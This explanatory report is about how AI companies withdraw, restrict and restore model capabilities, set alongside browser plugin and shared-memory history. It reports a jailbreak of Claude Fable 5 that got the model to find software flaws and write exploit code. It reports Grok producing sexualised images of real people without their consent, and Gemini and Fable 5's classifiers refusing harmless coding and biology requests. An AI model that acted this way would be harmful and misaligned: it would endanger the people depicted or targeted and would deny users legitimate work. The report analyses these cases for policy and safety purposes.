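It also didn't remove the capability. Custom GPTs could call outside services too. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT* explains that the apps it added in late 2025 are built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. In July 2026 OpenAI combined the apps with plugins from Codex, its programming product, and renamed the directory "Plugins", according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT Codex merge OpenAI combines apps and plugins*. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, on 11 December 2026 for most of the large organisations affected, and advising people to replace them with plugins.

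#### Switching one off in 2026

A ChatGPT plugin can now contain instructions for a task, connections to outside services, or both. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes how an administrator can disable up to 25 plugins at a time for a whole organisation. This is about the closest an AI product comes to the way a browser blocks a plugin. It is quick, though Codex can take up to six hours to refresh its list of plugins.

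Disabling a connection can break more than the administrator intended, because several plugins may share it. If two teams use different plugins that both read Slack, disabling the Slack connection stops both from reading it. It can also remove less than expected, because the plugins may stay visible and any instructions that don't need Slack may keep working.

Disconnecting a tool also doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI warns users of the plugin for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, that disconnecting it won't cancel a trade they have already submitted. Another tool may also provide the same access. A chatbot that has lost its email connector but can still control a web browser might reach the same inbox through the mail provider's website. To withdraw access to email, the company has to find every tool that can reach the inbox.

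As with Flash, asking users for permission is a milder option than withdrawal. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask every time, before making any change, or only before important changes, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. This protects people who read the request, but someone who has clicked "Allow" fifty times that week may not read it.

### Blocking requests

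Some uses of a chatbot, such as writing and drawing, need no tool. If people misuse these abilities, the chatbot's maker can add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each request or output and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The maker can respond quickly because adding or adjusting a classifier doesn't require retraining the main model.

A classifier also blocks some harmless requests, and these can outnumber the harmful ones it blocks. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so over 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Loosening the classifier would reduce these errors but let more harmful requests through. The model behind the classifier can still do everything it could before.

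### Grok's image editor, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Within a week in January 2026, the companies restricted its image editor by customer, type of request and country.

X had made the editor available to all its users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). Users could ask Grok's account to alter a photo of someone, and the account posted the result publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

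They estimated that at least 41% of these images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted sexualised images of men and children. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated a total of just over three million, including more than 23,000 of children. Many of the images showed real people who had never consented to them.

The companies then introduced these restrictions:

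| Date | Restriction | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying users can create or edit images with Grok on X | Paying users, and the separate Grok app, which was still free |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X stops editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for paying users | The Grok app and website |
| 14 January | X blocks such images of real people in countries where they are illegal | Other countries |

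#### Limiting it to paying users

Conger and colleagues report that charging for the editor sharply reduced the number of images. But many people with harmless uses lost the feature, since on the same researchers' cautious estimate, more than half of the images might not have been sexualised images of women. People who wanted to abuse the editor could still pay for it, and the British government complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

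X could in theory identify paying users more easily. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), the deepfake expert Henry Ajder doubted this would help much because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. He also pointed out that identifying an offender helps only after the image exists. Ashley St. Clair, one of the women targeted, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

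The restriction also applied only on X. The standalone Grok app still made pictures for people without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Restricting only one app is like blocking Flash in only one browser, except that the same company controlled both apps.

#### Blocking a type of picture

The restrictions of 14 January targeted the harm more directly. X announced them after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Grok's public account then did not respond to most requests to put women in bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule seems to have blocked images by type of clothing, even though the harm came from altering someone's picture without their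 consent.

Reuters tested what was left. Nine of its reporters gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked it to show the subjects in sexualised or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
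| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 | 29 |
| Share | 82% | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases in the first batch, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it they would use the image to degrade the person.

The lower rate in the second batch is weak evidence of improvement. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything, and with so few prompts, a gap this large would appear by chance at least one time in ten. Of the 24 prompts that produced no sexualised image, only seven led to a message calling the request inappropriate. Others got no response, a generic error or pictures of different people.

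Reuters also ran the same or nearly the same prompts through ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined. A company can evidently block such requests far more reliably than xAI did, though the tests don't show how well those rivals' safeguards would withstand a determined user.

By then, Malaysia and the Philippines had already lifted their blocks after X's announcement. The British regulator Ofcom had welcomed the announcement but kept its investigation open. Anyone could see that Grok's public account was producing fewer images, but only people who tested Grok could see what it produced in private.

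In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes were still on Grok's platform. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence by then that the new limits worked. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, accusing them of avoiding safeguards when they designed Grok. The company replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections whenever "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

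Restricting the public account was still worthwhile because it largely stopped altered images from appearing in front of millions of people, often under the victim's own posts. But xAI kept the capability and much of the access to it, so a stranger could still alter someone's photo in the app.

### Replacing a model version

A company can also withdraw the version of the model that causes trouble. This can be quick when customers can switch to another version, but it changes everything the model does, including the parts that worked well. Software that relied on the old version's behavior may need adjusting.

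OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. OpenAI's *Deprecations* allows a faster timetable when safety or compliance requires one. The company can also retire a model from one product and keep it in another. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept offering it through the API. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that some business customers kept GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until April.

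Replacing a version works best when the problem is specific to that version, such as a bad habit from its last round of training. It does little to remove a dangerous capability, because a newer model trained on much the same material will probably have it too, and may be better at it. Going back to an older version may not help either. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions when it isn't clear that they are free of the problem.

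### Why nobody can simply delete a skill

A model's knowledge and skills are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each piece of text slightly changes a vast number of weights, and the same weights are used for many skills, so chemistry and French aren't stored in separate places.

A hypothetical model has only two weights, 3 and 1. It answers questions about French using their sum, which is 4, and questions about chemistry using their difference, which is 2. If its developer deletes the first weight by setting it to 0, the sum becomes 1 and the difference becomes −1, so both skills are damaged. To remove only chemistry, the developer has to set both weights to 2, which keeps the sum at 4 and reduces the difference to 0.

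That is easy with two weights and a known rule for combining them, but a large model has many billions of weights, and researchers can trace only parts of how it uses them. Different skills also require some of the same knowledge. Much of what a model would need to know to help make a biological weapon is ordinary biology that medical students also need.

Developers more often train a model to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability. Someone who only ever gets refusals can't use the capability either way, but an attacker may still reach it by finding a request that the training didn't cover or, with access to the weights, by training the model again.

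### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Li and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) wrote more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They then trained a model with seven billion weights so that hazardous text scrambled its internal activity, while ordinary text was processed much as before. Its score on the biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point.

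That low score can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer uses it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell these apart. They gave the model back some of the removed information, then tested it on facts that couldn't be inferred from what they had given it, so correct answers had to come from what was still in the weights. With the unlearning methods of the time, they recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, which means most of the information had never been removed.

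Unlearning can still be useful for a model on the developer's own servers, where customers can't freely alter its weights and the developer can add classifiers and watch for misuse. But unlearning is a poor basis for releasing the weights publicly.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A list of terms flagged documents that might concern biological threats, and a classifier then examined those documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

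The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtering also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much.

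The models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the text they were given. So a model that never learned a fact may still be able to find it with a search tool and apply it. A developer that filters the training data but gives the model unrestricted web search has left part of the capability in the product.

Filtering training data more precisely may preserve more of a model's harmless knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This reduced medical skill as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to other skills. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered models handled medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained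 with one seven-thousandth of the compute. However, even these models were small by commercial standards, and medical knowledge may be easier to separate out than narrow dangerous knowledge spread thinly across ordinary science.

Filtering training data is too slow for an emergency because the developer has to train a new model, and it doesn't change the model already in use. It is closer to a browser maker deciding never to support plugins than to one removing them.

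Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to build a model with a removable part. During training, they directed what the model learned from biology articles into a chosen set of weights, then deleted those weights. Restoring the biology knowledge took about seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. This is the nearest thing so far to a removable plugin for a model. But the model was small and learned only from Wikipedia, and the developer has to choose what might need removing before training begins, whereas browser makers didn't have to predict in 1996 which plugins they would later regret.

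### Shutting down a model, and the copies that remain

Shutting down a model on the developer's own servers removes every capability it had, good and bad, and can take effect almost at once. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016 because of its offensive messages. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022 because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it, and worry that companies will hesitate to pull models built into many other products.

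The developer normally keeps the weights after a shutdown and can restart the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list stronger forms of shutdown, including destroying the model and banning its return until an independent review approves it. They also describe a scenario where partial withdrawal isn't enough, in which people use another company's leaked model to defeat the filters on a more capable one. The more capable model's developer considers keeping access for approved customers, but closes the model to everyone after deciding that attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

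Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, but researchers could still get the model's weights, which Meta had also released.

Microsoft tried to withdraw the weights themselves in April 2024. A team of its researchers had published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About a day later they took the models down, saying they had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing that Microsoft required before a release. People had already downloaded the files, and some put copies back online, which the licence allowed. Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was unusually dangerous.

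Anyone with a copy of WizardLM-2 could keep using it without contacting Microsoft. Adobe had disabled many installed copies of Flash through an update, but model weights are a file of numbers with no updater. A developer could add an expiry date to the program that runs the weights, but users could run the same weights with a different program.

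## Which withdrawn capabilities come back, and on what conditions?

A company that switches off a feature on its own servers can switch it back on at any time, whereas Microsoft could not recall the downloaded copies of WizardLM-2. Some products return because users want them, as GPT-4o did in 2025. If a company withdrew something because it was dangerous, we need to know what the company has done about the danger. It may have removed the cause, put up a barrier that keeps the cause from doing harm, or done neither and waited for people to lose interest. Malaysia and the Philippines, for example, unblocked Grok while it was still failing Reuters' tests.

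### Shared memory after Spectre

Browser makers have withdrawn at least one important feature for security reasons and later restored it. SharedArrayBuffer lets several parts of a web page's code work on the same memory at once, which speeds up demanding programs such as audio software. Google added it to Chrome in July 2017 and removed it six months later, according to the company's *SharedArrayBuffer updates in Android Chrome 88 and Desktop Chrome 91*.

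The reason was Spectre, a flaw in the design of many processors that became public in January 2018. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it touched stays in a small, fast memory. A hostile page could make the processor touch secret data, then time how long it took to fetch different items. The item that arrived fastest revealed part of the secret. These time differences are far below a millionth of a second, so the attacker needed a very precise clock.

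Browser makers quickly made their built-in clocks less precise, but a page could still make its own clock with SharedArrayBuffer. One part of the page's code added 1 to a shared number over and over, and another part read the number before and after an event. If the number went from 5,000 to 5,040, the event had taken 40 ticks. Google couldn't degrade this clock without seriously harming legitimate programs, so it disabled the whole feature. In *Disabling SharedArrayBuffer*, BradN (2018) told developers on 5 January that the change was temporary and took effect that day. Google believed few sites used the feature yet, though it knew of some.

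#### Why the restored feature was safer

Browser makers could not repair the flaw, which was in the processors, so they limited what an attacker could reach. A hostile page could use Spectre most easily against data in its own process, the area of memory that the operating system gives to one running program. Chrome began to put each site in a separate process, so the page could still build its clock, but the user's bank data would no longer be in the same process. With that separation in place, Google restored SharedArrayBuffer on desktop computers on 30 July 2018. Phones couldn't handle the extra processes, so Google left it disabled there.

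This left a gap, because web pages can include pictures and scripts from other sites, which the browser fetches using the visitor's logins. A hostile page could bring a private picture from another site into its own process and read it there. Chrome blocked data that was obviously of the wrong type, but real pictures still got through.

The browser makers closed the gap by attaching a condition to shared memory. A page that wants to use it must send two short instructions, called headers, that prevent the page from loading other sites' content unless those sites agree. Firefox restored the feature on these terms in July 2020. Chrome for Android followed in January 2021, in the same release that dropped Flash.

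An attacker can send the headers too, but gains nothing, because the page then can't load the bank's picture without the bank's consent. The browser therefore doesn't have to decide which sites are honest.

Mozilla also prepared for the barrier to fail. *Safely reviving shared memory* (2020) describes a switch, normally off, that makes the parts of a page's code take turns instead of running at the same time. The homemade clock needs two parts running together, so turning the switch on would disable the clock while websites kept working. If researchers find another attack like Spectre, Mozilla may not have to withdraw shared memory again.

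#### Taking some of it back

Desktop Chrome had offered shared memory without the headers since 2018, and many sites depended on that. *Intent to Ship* (Vahl, 2020) proposed requiring the headers there too. At the time, 1.6% of page loads used shared memory without them, 1,600 times the level at which Chrome's engineers usually consider removing something. They approved the plan anyway, partly because a site could keep the feature by adding the headers, and partly because code that used it without them already failed in Firefox. One engineer added that the feature had changed so often since Spectre that the sites using it were probably still under active development.

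Facebook and Twitter adapted quickly, but some smaller companies could not. One made an interior design tool that retailers such as IKEA and Home Depot offered to their customers. The company needed the retailers to mark their files as safe to share, but the retailers didn't want to.

The requirement arrived with Chrome 92 in the summer of 2021, a version later than planned (Google, *SharedArrayBuffer updates in Android Chrome 88 and Desktop Chrome 92*, 2021). Sites that weren't ready could register for an exemption. Google planned to end the exemption with version 93, then with version 96, and in September 2021 Vahl asked to extend it to version 103. By then, use without the headers had fallen to about 0.36% of page loads. Google had spared many sites a wait of two or three years by restoring the feature early, behind a partial barrier, but it then had to move the sites that had come to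 depend on that version when the full barrier was ready.

### Three AI products that came back

Companies have since withdrawn and restored several AI features and models. Three cases have fairly clear dates:

| | Trigger | Time to withdrawal | Time away | Change on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people | Inaccurate and offensive pictures | About three weeks after launch | About six months | New image model, more testing, paying users first |
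| Microsoft Recall | Security experts' warnings | 24 days after it was announced, and five days before release | About ten months past the planned release | Off unless the user turns it on, stronger encryption, Windows Hello sign-in |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A US government order | Three days after release | 19 days for Fable 5, about two weeks for the first Mythos 5 users | New safety classifier for Fable 5, promises to the government |

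### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google added a picture generator to its chatbot, Gemini. About three weeks later, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people after users, including Elon Musk, complained that it showed historical figures as the wrong race. Morris (2024) reported the decision on 22 February in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*.

The cause was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a mix of people, which someone asking for a picture of football players may well want. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that this tuning made no exception for requests where a mix was plainly wrong. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, promised extensive testing before the feature came back. Google's chief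 executive, Sundar Pichai, also promised better launch procedures in a note to staff that Michigan Public (2024) quoted.

Google announced on 28 August that Gemini would again generate images of people, according to 9to5Google (2024). The feature used a new image model, Imagen 3, and was at first available only to paying customers who wrote in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product fail. It also rules out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of children, and very violent or sexual scenes.

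In this case Google could remove the cause, its own faulty tuning, by tuning a new model differently, and it probably did so at least in part. But the announcement gives no error rates for the old or the new version, so outsiders had to take the improvement on trust or test it themselves. The bans it lists mostly address other harms, such as fake pictures of real people, and would do little to prevent inaccurate pictures of medieval soldiers. Because Google started with a smaller group of users, fewer people would see any remaining mistakes, and Google could correct them before the feature reached everyone.

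### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as the main selling point of a new line of PCs due on 18 June. Recall takes frequent screenshots and uses AI to make them searchable, so someone who vaguely remembers a recipe can find it without knowing which site it was on. But the screenshots might also include private messages, a bank balance and a letter from a doctor.

Security experts objected before any customer had the feature, and on 7 June Microsoft announced changes, which Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) sets out:

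- Recall would stay off unless the user chose to turn it on.
- The user would have to set up Windows Hello, which can check a face or fingerprint, and prove they were present before searching the pictures.
- The computer would decrypt the pictures only after that check, and would encrypt the search index too.

On 13 June Microsoft decided that these changes weren't enough for a general release and that volunteer testers should get Recall first. Testers got it on 22 November, when Microsoft published *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). Axios' *Microsoft makes delayed AI Recall feature available* (2025) reported that everyone else with a suitable PC could get it in April 2025.

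Microsoft announced nearly all the conditions for Recall's return on 7 June, so most of the ten months went into building and testing them. Recall still has to keep a record of the screen to be useful, so the source of the risk remains. Microsoft made the record harder for other people to open and reduced the number of computers that have one. The second change may matter more, because someone who ignores Recall now has no record to steal, whereas an unused plugin still put its owner at risk. This change offers less protection to that person's friends, whose messages can still appear in screenshots on somebody else's computer.

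Because Microsoft held Recall back before release, no users lost a feature they already relied on. The delay mostly hurt Microsoft, which had to sell the new PCs on speed and battery life instead. It told Axios that it may have lost some momentum as a result.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a Claude model that it considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public, with safety classifiers and other safeguards meant to keep users from reaching the model's dangerous skills.

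Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That evening Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

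#### Why Americans lost access too

The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. A company can usually tell which country a connection comes from, but not the user's nationality. If a Canadian engineer in Texas uses an employer's account, the company can't distinguish them from an American colleague. Many people also use Claude through other companies' software, and Anthropic may never know who they are.

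Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. The company could therefore comply only by shutting everyone out, though with a few months' notice it might have asked business customers to vouch for their staff.

#### What Amazon's researchers had found

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it.

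Whether that is dangerous depends on how hard the flaws are to find. When Anthropic later explained its safeguards, it sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Group | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing code to exploit a flaw during a security test | Block it until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
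| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow it |

Anthropic tested other models to help classify the Amazon findings. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the flaws. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had got past the precautionary part of the safeguards but had reached only routine defensive work.

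If attackers could have got these findings from Kimi or GPT-5.5, the suspension did little to keep the findings from them. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. Someone else might have taken the technique further, although Anthropic's review found no sign that the technique unlocked the skills that made Mythos 5 special.

#### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited laws that control civilian technology an adversary's military intelligence services might use, but he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest early account. Fortune (2026) reports him as saying that a trusted partner had warned the government about the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei had refused. Anthropic said it had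 received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak and called the order a misunderstanding.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Semafor) reported a further concern that someone in China might have gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities. Semafor couldn't establish which organisation had gained access or how. This concern would explain the form of the order better than the jailbreak does, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American as for a foreigner. A better classifier on Fable 5 would not address it.

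In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He denied that it was "based on a phone call", after reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said they did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, assesses such models. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and found both extraordinarily strong. That result makes it harder to argue that the original safeguards were too weak.

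Still, the government had some grounds for caution on 12 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, so anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had access to capabilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for the public. Officials had just learned of a way past some of those safeguards and couldn't immediately know its extent. Anthropic had also acknowledged that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that allows a wide range of harmful uses.

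Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without success, and that every company's safeguards have narrow gaps. It argued that if one such gap were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. This is a strong argument against making the order a general rule. It is weaker against a pause of a few days while experts examined the report, but the order had no end date.

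Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the government's concern had a factual basis, given the abilities reported for these models, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

#### What changed before they returned

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give it to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Officials could approve these organisations one by one, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended on judging each request.

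Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic had also promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

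The main technical change was a new safety classifier, trained to recognise the Amazon researchers' technique, which it blocks in over 99% of cases. If it failed one time in 100, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic expects little harm from this because the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors for misuse. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

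When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws as Fable 5. For the requests in Amazon's report, the new barrier mainly changes which of Anthropic's models answers. It is more useful as a precaution, because it keeps people who try this approach from using the stronger model, which might have helped them more.

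Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Debugging is on Anthropic's own list of things Fable 5 should allow. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days that coding had become more restricted and that Fable 5 refused basic questions about biology.

Biology had a separate classifier. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, because a precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer. It later rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in tests this cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had come to judge most of the diverted questions safe to answer. Questions about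 virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains of limited use to professional biologists.

The model that came back had the same skills as before, so the cause of the risk remained. Anthropic added a barrier that estimates from a request's wording whether it is harmful, which is one reason the company has to accept a trade-off between missing attacks and refusing customers. The browser makers' barrier for shared memory didn't need such an estimate, because it removed what the attacker wanted to read. That is partly why they could restore shared memory to any site that followed the rules.

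#### The cost to customers

Nobody seems to have measured publicly how much the suspension harmed Anthropic's customers. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure includes everyone who could use it, whether or not they needed it. Fortune (2026) called large European companies collateral damage in a dispute between Anthropic and the American government. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, went to court to overturn the order.

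Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that affected companies had to find every internal tool that called either model, including tools set to adopt the newest model automatically, and send those requests elsewhere. They also had to check whether their contracts and internal rules allowed the substitute. A company could do this in an afternoon if it used Claude in one place, but might need much longer if it didn't know where its software used Claude.

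FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its central forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion. It lowered its estimate of the chance that the company would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026, earlier than the forecast's central date.

The damage was probably modest for most customers too, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and Opus 4.8 was still available. Few companies could have rebuilt their work around the new model in that time. For the same reasons, the case is a poor guide to what would happen if a government stopped a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

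### Grading a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had looked at the same report and disagreed about how serious it was, with no agreed way to settle the question. Anthropic therefore began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on the draft on 3 July. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

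| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do this with other tools | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

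The sum gives a level from 0 (for information only) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, for example when no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0, however easy and well known the jailbreak is.

In Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's jailbreak produced no capability gain, so it would be rated level 0 and the government would have had no reason to act. An official could object that the scale measures what one group of researchers obtained, when the greater concern in the first few days is what others might obtain in the same way. Reviewers can raise a score, which partly answers this objection, but they would need some evidence to justify it. Anthropic promises to start work on countermeasures for the most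 severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms how serious they are, but that promise doesn't cover when a company should withdraw a model.

A jailbreak's score on the scale also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have scored high because no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

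A company could also restore a withdrawn capability unchanged after a year because its rivals' models had caught up. This makes sense for that one company, since withholding the capability would no longer protect anybody. But if every company measures its own model against everyone else's, the amount of help to attackers that counts as harmless will grow with each new release.

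## How much notice do developers need before a model is withdrawn?

Fable 5's customers had no warning of its suspension in June 2026, but companies retire most AI models on a date they have announced. They usually do so because of cost. Anthropic explains that the expense and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number, so it retires old models as it releases new ones. Most of these retirements have little to do with danger, but there have been dozens of them, with notice periods from two weeks to a year, and programmers have publicly described how they coped. Their accounts are the best available guide to how much warning people would need if a company withdrew a model because of risk.

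### Why a retired model is harsher than an outdated library

Programmers build much of their software from libraries, collections of ready-made code that they copy into their own projects. When a library's maker stops supporting it, the copies keep working, but nobody fixes new flaws in them. A programmer who ignores the warning that support is ending may have no trouble for years. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites earlier studies of Java and other languages in which many programmers never responded to such warnings.

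A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and applications send it requests over the internet. Each request includes the model's name, which the server stops accepting after the shutdown date, so every request fails. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of retirements, tells developers to expect a 404 error, the standard code for something a server can't find. The railway depot in Dalian could reinstall an old copy of Flash, but nobody can do that with a hosted model. That helps if the model is dangerous, because no unpatched copies stay in use, but a developer who misses the date has a broken product.

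### What the providers promise

The three companies make different promises to developers who use their models through an API:

| Provider | Minimum notice | Requests after the retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions, as little as two weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail |
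| Google | An earliest possible date for some stable models; at least two weeks for previews, according to Kim | Fail, or go to a newer model |

Anthropic used to promise more notice than it does now. In autumn 2024, its *Model Deprecations* page offered at least six months' notice for most publicly released models and guaranteed that each new model would stay available for at least a year. The company still lists an earliest retirement date for its current models, normally a year after release, so people who adopt a model early get the most protection. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after its release, on 61 days' notice. A company that had built a product on it three months before its retirement would have learned one month later that it had to switch models.

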